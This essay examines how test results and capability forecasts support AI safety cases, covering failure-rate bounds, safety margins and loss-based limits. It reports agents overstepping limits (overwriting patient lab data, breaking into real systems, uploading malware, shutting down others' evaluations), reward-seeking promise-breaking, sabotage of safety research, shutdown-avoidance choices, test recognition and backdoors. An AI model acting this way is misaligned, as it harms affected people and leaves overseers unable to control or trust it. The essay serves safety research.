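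*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit, and the agent can edit their files. The model MiniMax-M2.7 decided that these results were probably typing errors and overwrote all 25. A model that couldn't write the necessary commands would have left the records alone, whatever its tendencies.

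Across the benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in 36% of runs and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in 29%. The larger model may have been better at finding loopholes, in which case some of the smaller model's good behaviour came from lack of skill. But the difference is only six runs out of 80, and chance could explain it.

Testers can check whether a model is unable or unwilling to take a forbidden action by making the action easy. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack needed only simple techniques, so any model that held back was probably unwilling. None of eight production models attacked, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The test could therefore detect a tendency to attack, at least in this scenario.

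### From clean tests to safe use

The argument that a model will behave safely because it behaved well in tests has several premises:

| Premise | Does it assume that nothing has shifted? |
|---|---|
| The testers would have noticed the behaviour if it had occurred | No |
| The tests offered opportunities that the model was able to take | Only when someone applies the result to a more capable model |
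| The testers ran enough independent trials | No |
| The model behaves the same way in use as in tests | Yes, about its situation |
| Each kind of task is as common in use as in the tests | Yes, about its situation |
| The model in use has the same abilities and tendencies as the tested one | Yes, about the model |
| The number of failures, and the harm from each, will be acceptable | Yes, about how much work people give it and how closely they check it |

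Running more trials strengthens only the premise about sample size. Developers who rely on test results in a safety case need separate evidence for the other premises.

### What zero failures can establish

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

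Test runs are often not independent. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, each with two wordings. A model that behaves well with one wording will probably behave well with the other. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the upper limit on the failure rate from the 40 scenarios, which gave 8.8%. The same method would have given 4.5% for 80 independent runs. Repeating each of the 40 scenarios 75 times would produce 3,000 runs but reveal little about how the model behaves in other scenarios.

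The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the tests. Suppose a model always misbehaves in one kind of situation, which makes up one test task in 10,000. 3,000 trials have a 74% chance of missing it. If that situation makes up 1% of real tasks, the failure rate in use will be 1%, ten times the bound.

Testers who see no failures may change the tests until some appear. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) had to do this at the UK AI Security Institute for *Propensity Inference*, because the first versions of their tests typically produced no misbehaviour. The resulting failure rate partly reflects how hard the testers looked, so it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. This is one reason the researchers studied how the rate changed when they altered one feature of a situation.

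### Lower rates and more opportunities

A model can become safer per task and still cause more failures. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2% while the number of tasks rises from 1,000 to 10,000, expected failures double from 10 to 20. The total falls only if the failure rate drops by a larger factor than use grows, and a lower failure rate gives people a reason to use the model more.

A more capable model's failures can also do more harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model well above the company's capability trend, calls it the best-aligned model Anthropic had released on essentially every measure. But it also says the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Staff used Mythos Preview more widely than earlier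 models, often with more access and less supervision.

In one simulated test, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model. During internal use, Anthropic nevertheless saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user. A model can make this mistake only if it has access to shared systems.

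Anthropic reviewed the first version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. About a dozen sets of tests found no sign of coherent harmful goals, but the worst behaviour emerged only in use. Anthropic says the tests missed it because it was rare, the automated tester was poor at imitating very long work sessions, and the small group with access couldn't reproduce the variety of tasks that staff later gave the model.

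Anthropic attributes the greater risk to new abilities and new uses, since the model's tendencies looked better than before. That explanation fits less well with a test in which outside testers started models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. This situation may never arise in normal use, but the result shows that better average behaviour can hide worse behaviour in a particular setting.

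### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

Testers can learn more from each query by measuring how close it came to producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that a given query would produce a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if every answer the testers saw was harmless.

They then looked at how this probability, p, rises among the most dangerous queries. On the scale −ln(−ln p), the results tend to follow a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, so a forecaster can extend the line. This is equivalent to multiplying −ln p by a constant each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the constant is two-thirds:

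| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

A tester with 1,000 queries sees only the first two rows and forecasts the others. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten highest values in the sample.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% would count as correct if the true risk was anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But across all the misuse tests that forecast the risk from the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all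 the queries.

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that told the model what kind of assistant it was, and forecast the highest probability of the bad choice that any such instructions would produce. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

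Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source, and they study only a change in the number of queries. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may find new uses for a model. Their forecasts also apply only to the model that produced the data, so a successor needs new measurements.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

Reinforcement learning can change a model's tendencies while improving its abilities. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected the grader, the program that scores its work, to reward. In ordinary training, both usually lead to the same behaviour, so good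 behaviour doesn't show which one the model is following.

The researchers separated them by training two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish a coding task by breaking that promise.

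| What the documents said the grader rewards | Promises broken, early in training | Promises broken, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later.

Given these results, a test could miss the change. Suppose the model expects a reward for honesty in 90% of test cases and a reward for finishing in the rest. The share of broken promises would fall from about 26% to 17% during training, which would look like progress. If those proportions were reversed once the model was in use, the share would rise from 38% to 79%. In economic forecasting terms, a coefficient has changed, and this causes the largest prediction errors when the average situation shifts too. The old electricity model failed in the same way during a long cold spell.

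A broader measure gave a similar result. The researchers also invented preferences about harmless details of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested four copies of o3 on 14 kinds of task. On average across all 14, the later copies sided with the grader more. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two.

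Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, but a single run isn't enough to establish how fast. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, and the copies of o3 lacked the safety training that a developer would normally add before release. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early copy break far fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

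### When the assumed situation is wrong

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find information hidden on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had therefore predicted how they would behave in a sealed exercise, rather than in the situation they were actually in.

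Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It kept stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's.

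Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, was the first account of three of the incidents. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to think the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that they also involved recklessness and biased reasoning, with the models reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

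The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, clearer evidence should have stopped it. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A forecaster should therefore expect similar behaviour wherever the evidence leaves some doubt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access, so the configuration error can't be the whole explanation.

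Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on permission. In replays, it acted against the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was genuine barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. A single failure rate for "security exercises" would not show these differences.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs of this severity, or one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. When Anthropic built a simulation with an unsolvable task and a route to outside systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the contrast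 with one in 69 million shows how much a failure rate depends on which situations are counted.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

### Models that recognise tests

A model's average behaviour can also differ between tests and real use because the model can sometimes tell them apart. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

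Whether this matters depends on how differently the model behaves when it suspects a test. Suppose it fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't, and that it never suspects a test in real use. If it suspected a test in 29% of test cases, the measured failure rate would be 0.74%, compared with a true rate of 1% in use. If it suspected a test in 95% of test cases, the measured rate would be about 0.15%, and the true rate would be nearly seven times as high.

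An unconvincing test could also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Without knowing whether unconvincing tests make models look better or worse overall, a forecaster can't correct for the error by simply raising every failure rate.

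Some critics doubt that good test results reveal much about a model's aims. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service exams, who would write outstanding essays on Confucian ethics whether or not he believed them. Models should get better at working out what an examiner wants as they become more capable, so their scores should rise. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, rejects the view that present-day alignment is meaningless, but agrees that current safeguards would be inadequate for a superhuman system. The experiment with o3 supports part of Yudkowsky's point, since the late copy looked more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded. But a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons is still useful in situations like those in the tests.

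### Gradual change across models

Many measures of behaviour have changed gradually, which supports extrapolating from earlier results. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that starts a model partway through a misaligned course of action. Claude 3 Haiku declined to continue about 58% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 94% for GPT-5.2. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size did, probably because newer models had received newer safety training.

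Järviniemi and colleagues studied whether the causes of misbehaviour change as models become more capable. They collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 settings, and varied 12 features of each setting. Six features were strategic, such as whether someone planned to replace the AI, and six were not, such as the date. Strategic features explained about half of the features' effect on behaviour, and their share showed no trend with capability. More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's, though this varied widely between models.

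Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to fit scaling curves to alignment itself. The formula is

B = aN^α

where N stands for the model's capability and B is the effort needed to keep a given risk below a fixed level. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for the attitudes that models stated. At 0.48, a model ten times larger needs only about three times the effort. The results were inconclusive for flattery and for a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When the trainers didn't know the trigger, the backdoor survived safety training at four of five sizes. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

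These trends cover only behaviours that someone had already chosen to measure. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) asserts that unsafe tendencies usually emerge unpredictably as models grow, but its evidence is a single assessment of honesty. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gives a better example of unexpected behaviour. Researchers trained models on a narrow set of bad examples and were surprised when the models became misaligned much more broadly. This change came from different training data, with no increase in model size.

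Even behaviours that testers measure may not improve steadily. Li and colleagues compared nine families of models with their predecessors, and rule-breaking fell in five but rose in four. Anthropic later scored its models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. Models before Mythos Preview averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and Mythos Preview averaged 2.4. The average then rose to about 4 for Mythos 5, before falling to 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

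Anthropic found that leaving out certain training exercises likely contributed to the setback. The exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and it released the one without because staff found it more usable and its slightly worse alignment results were within the normal variation between training runs. A later experiment that added more of these exercises to a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 lowered its score to 2.8. Anyone who knew about the change in training had reason to doubt the trend before Mythos 5 came out, although the test results alone gave little sign of how serious the effect would be.

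## Safety cases that depend on a capability forecast

A developer can avoid predicting how a model will behave by showing that it is unable to cause the harm in question. This is called an inability argument. For example, if a model can't break into a bank's computers, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would try or whether a monitor would catch it.

Anthropic relied on such an argument in its February 2026 Risk Report when it assessed the danger that AI might automate research and development (R&D), including research on AI itself. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was therefore very low.

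### Forecasts inside an inability argument

A test shows what a model did on the day. To conclude that the model will be safe for months of use, a developer also has to predict that users won't get much more out of it than the testers did. That prediction can easily be wrong. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, small models that seemed to be guessing could do a task after some extra training on it.

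The developer must also predict that better tools and further training will add little to the model's abilities, and that the next test will come before the model or its successor reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic openly made a forecast of this kind in 2025, when it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion also covered future models within a specified scope.

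For the forecast in its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for them to show its limits. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found the survey's answer options too coarse to support the conclusion. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

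Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so corrections could only lower the estimate.

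METR also questioned the threshold. If AI ran every experiment and people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously before AI had fully replaced anyone. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without explicitly arguing that AI would automate it first.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results by then, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

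Evidence from a model's use can be strong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could automate such a field, and an 80% chance that someone would report it within three months if it could. After three months without a report, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2%. However, a developer gets this evidence only by releasing the model, so the evidence can't justify the release.

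### Relying on safeguards or good behaviour

A developer can also argue that safeguards would stop a harmful attempt, or that the model wouldn't make one. A capability jump weakens these arguments less directly.

| Argument | Main premise | Effect of a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm | The premise may become false at once |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors and limits on access stop harmful attempts | The safeguards remain, but the developer tested them against a weaker model |
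| Tendencies | The model won't try to cause the harm | The tendency may be the same, but earlier models' good records may have reflected a lack of ability |

Safeguards can also fail without a jump in capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts that Anthropic revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks after disclosing a gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. The company took eleven months to notice the gap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

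Gaps in a safeguard become more dangerous as models become more capable. For example, a filter might miss one dangerous request in 1,000. These misses do no harm while the model is unable to give useful answers to such requests. Once it can, 10,000 dangerous requests produce about ten harmful answers, even though the filter's miss rate is unchanged.

Combining the three arguments helps most if they fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is then 1 in 1,000. A 5% chance of a capability jump that lets the model cause the harm, evade the monitor and recognise the tests would raise this to just over 5%.

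Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, that further progress in pretraining will bring new capabilities that developers may not be testing for. Pachocki also expects the same progress to make the main methods of checking alignment worse and to lead models to recognise tests more often.

A model's limited capabilities may still be the strongest part of a safety case that also covers safeguards and behaviour. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's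 safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Even so, a capability jump would remove the evidence they found most convincing.

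### Forecasts that justify a policy

Central banks publish forecasts with explanations, and often use both to justify their decisions. In *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) call this combination a forediction. They argue that when forecasts fail systematically, the explanation and any policy based on it almost always fail too, even if the forecasting model is sound.

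They illustrate the difference with Apollo 13, which never landed on the Moon because an oxygen tank exploded on the way. NASA's forecast of when the crew would land and what the mission would achieve was badly wrong, but Newton's laws still held, and NASA used the same calculations to bring the crew home.

Castle and colleagues propose four checks:

1. Does the explanation match the numerical forecast? Researchers can test this by working out what numbers the text implies.
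2. Did the forecasts fail systematically, and the explanation with them?
3. Did the policy depend on that explanation?
4. Did the policy itself cause the failure, by changing how the economy behaves?

Policy based on a wrong forecast can do a lot of damage. Castle and colleagues cite an estimate that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of output and inflation were too high in 2007–08, and that the resulting tight monetary policy reduced real growth by almost 1.5 percentage points.

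In an inability argument, the developer forecasts that a model will stay below a dangerous level of ability, explains why, and uses this to justify releasing it. If the model turns out to be above that level, the justification no longer holds.

Smaller errors fit the theory less well. A central bank can do harm by forecasting inflation too high or too low, but a safety case becomes dangerous only if the developer underestimates the model. Suppose models become dangerous at 200 points on some index. The developer forecasts 185 for the next model, and it scores 192. The forecast was 7 points too low, but the decision to go ahead did no harm because the model is below 200. Castle and colleagues accept that bad forecasters can be good policymakers, though they consider this less likely when the errors are systematic.

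The reasoning that led to 185 was still wrong, and only 8 points remain before the danger level. A developer who treats the safe outcome as proof that the safety case worked will probably underestimate the next model too. It would be better to rebuild the case after a miss of this size, even though the model stayed below the danger level.

The last check, whether the policy changed the process, matters particularly for AI companies. A company might let its researchers use a new model because it expects the model to have little effect on research speed. If the model then speeds up their work, the next model will be stronger than the safety case assumed.

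### Thresholds met on expectation

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows why the text is worth checking against the numbers. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

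METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the earlier pace was 13.6 AECI points a year, 1.97 and 2 times that pace differ by 0.4 points a year, which is far too small to measure. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of progress. As Cotra explains, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

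On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

That week, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's investigation that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

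Acting on an expectation can save a lot of time. METR based its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up on a year of data, but the confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had waited until the whole interval was above two, it would not have met the threshold in November.

People can disagree about how much progress to expect, and outsiders can't check a forecast based on unpublished data. A company that wanted to avoid crossing its own threshold could forecast less progress. A rule that counts either observed or expected progress limits this somewhat, because clear enough measurements of progress would still trigger the threshold, whatever the company had forecast.

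### How much margin to leave

A developer who tests only occasionally should stop some distance below the dangerous level. If ability grows by r points a year, t is the time between tests in years, and J is the largest jump the developer wants to allow for, the margin is

margin = r × t + J

At 13.6 AECI points a year, steady progress adds 3.4 points between quarterly tests. A margin that also covers one jump the size of Claude Mythos Preview's (5.8 points) would be 9.2 points.

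If the dangerous level is 200 and the latest model scores 195, steady progress of 3.4 points would bring the next model to 198.4, so a developer with a safety margin of 3.4 would go ahead. If capabilities also jump by 5.8 points, the next model will score 204.2, and the developer will find out only when it runs the test. A developer with a margin of 9.2, which covers both increases, would have stopped at 190.8.

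The margin also depends on the pace and on how often the developer tests:

| Pace and time between tests | Margin for steady progress | Margin with one jump of 5.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year, three months | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| 13.6 points a year, six months | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 27.2 points a year, three months | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 27.2 points a year, six months | 13.6 | 19.4 |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. The August report came out on the 14th, a month after the date of the models METR considered. At the old pace, a month adds another 1.1 points.

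The score of Anthropic's best internal model rose by 10.5 points between August and November 2026, enough to exceed the 9.2-point margin. A developer who allowed for a jump but kept assuming the old pace of progress would not have been prepared for a shift in the trend.

The next jump may also be larger than 5.8 points. Anthropic fitted its trend to eight models, and Mythos Preview was the ninth. If every model were equally likely to land furthest above the trend, the next one would have a one-in-ten chance of landing further above it than Mythos Preview did. The chance that at least one of the next ten would do so is 10/19, or 53%. This calculation doesn't estimate how large the new record would be.

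It also assumes that future jumps will have the same kinds of causes as past ones. Todd suggested that Mythos Preview might have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. If the next jump comes from a new training method instead, the size of the last one would be a poor guide to it.

A general index may also understate a jump in the skill that matters. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend on the AECI, but about seven months ahead in hacking on Epoch AI's newer tests. At the old pace, seven months of progress is 7.9 points. A developer worried about cyberattacks would need a larger margin than one based on the index, and would need to know which score corresponds to a dangerous level of hacking ability.

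A larger margin means stopping sooner. At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. If no jump occurs, people wait that much longer than necessary for a safe and useful model, unless the developer can make the safety case another way.

### Expiry dates and alarms

A safety case can have an expiry date, after which the developer must make the case again. With a dangerous level T and a latest score S, it should last for no more than

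(T − S − J)/r

years. If T is 200, S is 185 and J is 5.8, this is eight months at 13.6 points a year but only four at twice that pace. A developer who uses the old pace after a trend shift will set the date too late.

An expiry rule based on the score instead of the date avoids this problem. In this example, the case would lapse as soon as the company's best model, released or not, had gained 9.2 points. The company would have to test its internal models often enough to notice when that happens. Neither rule helps once a developer has published a model's weights or someone has stolen them, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

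A developer can also order extra tests whenever a model scores well above the forecast, but it is hard to decide how large the gap must be. The next table is for a hypothetical developer that tests 12 models a year and whose models' scores normally vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Surprise that triggers extra tests | False alarms per year | Chance of catching a real jump of 5.8 points |
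|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.9 | 82% |
| 5 points | 0.6 | 61% |
| 8 points | 0.05 | 23% |

If each false alarm delays a release by two weeks, the most sensitive rule adds nearly four weeks of delay a year. That seems reasonable for a rule that catches four real jumps in five. But thorough checks can take much longer than two weeks (METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven), and staff may take alarms less seriously after several false ones.

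An alarm also can't go off until the surprising model exists. The extra tests protect people only if the developer finishes them before using the model widely, including inside the company. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the first version of Mythos Preview before broad internal use, which would leave little time for the extra tests.

### Updating the case, or replacing it

Developers can revise a safety case between scheduled reports as evidence arrives. METR's May review recommended watching indicators that might change before model scores do, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power) and how much the company spends on different parts of AI research. If efficiency rose rapidly, the company could learn before its next model was ready that it had assumed too slow a pace of progress.

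It helps if a company decides in advance what evidence would invalidate its safety case. Otherwise it may look for mistakes only in results it finds inconvenient, much as Anthropic followed up only on the more worrying survey answers. METR suggested neutral wording and a larger sample, which would reduce this problem in future surveys.

The most durable safety cases would still work if a model turned out to be much more capable than expected. A developer could come closer to this standard by testing its safeguards against its strongest internal model before releasing a weaker one. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points above the newly released Fable 5.2. Safeguards that could contain the stronger model would allow for a capability jump somewhat larger than Mythos Preview's.

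This wouldn't protect the company from the stronger model's successor, and it would take staff and computing power away from other work. The October review also suggests that arguments from safeguards and alignment weren't yet strong enough to replace arguments from inability. Until they are, a developer whose model reaches the margin may have no good option but to wait.

### Limits tied to pretraining loss

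OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss would require the whole industry to wait. Developers could continue after reaching a milestone, and Pachocki's example of one is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling as fast as it has since February, OpenAI will reach that range in two and a half to four months. At the slower average pace since GPT-4, it would take ten to sixteen months.

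With a limit on loss, nobody has to know which pace is right, because developers stop at the same loss whenever they reach it. But they still have to predict what a model with that loss can do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, summarised in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

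Companies could also get around the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but its abilities don't. Kaplan thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its loss on such text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but to find subtler ones they might need to inspect the training data and code, or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

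Even honest figures can be misleading when companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.25, the loss per token is 1.39 when the word is one token but 0.69 when it is two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, although the prediction is equally good. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

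Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Castle and colleagues' last check is meant to catch policies like this, which change the behaviour they were based on. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

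Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall ability would have stopped o3 before GPT-4.5. But these quantities are harder to measure than loss, and the best models already score too high on many tests for those tests to measure further gains.

A limit on loss could also lead to a large jump later. Lorica mentions Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the wait finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods would accumulate. Someone could leak or steal them, and a company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended or the company broke it. For example, if new methods added 8 points of capability a year and the limit lasted a year, the next model could gain 8 points at once.

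Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because slower progress now may be worth more than the faster progress it causes later. They would like it better if companies also limited research on training methods. They add that the limits could be lifted gradually. Four steps of 2 points each, with a full round of tests after each, would be much easier to fit within a safety margin than a single jump of 8 points.
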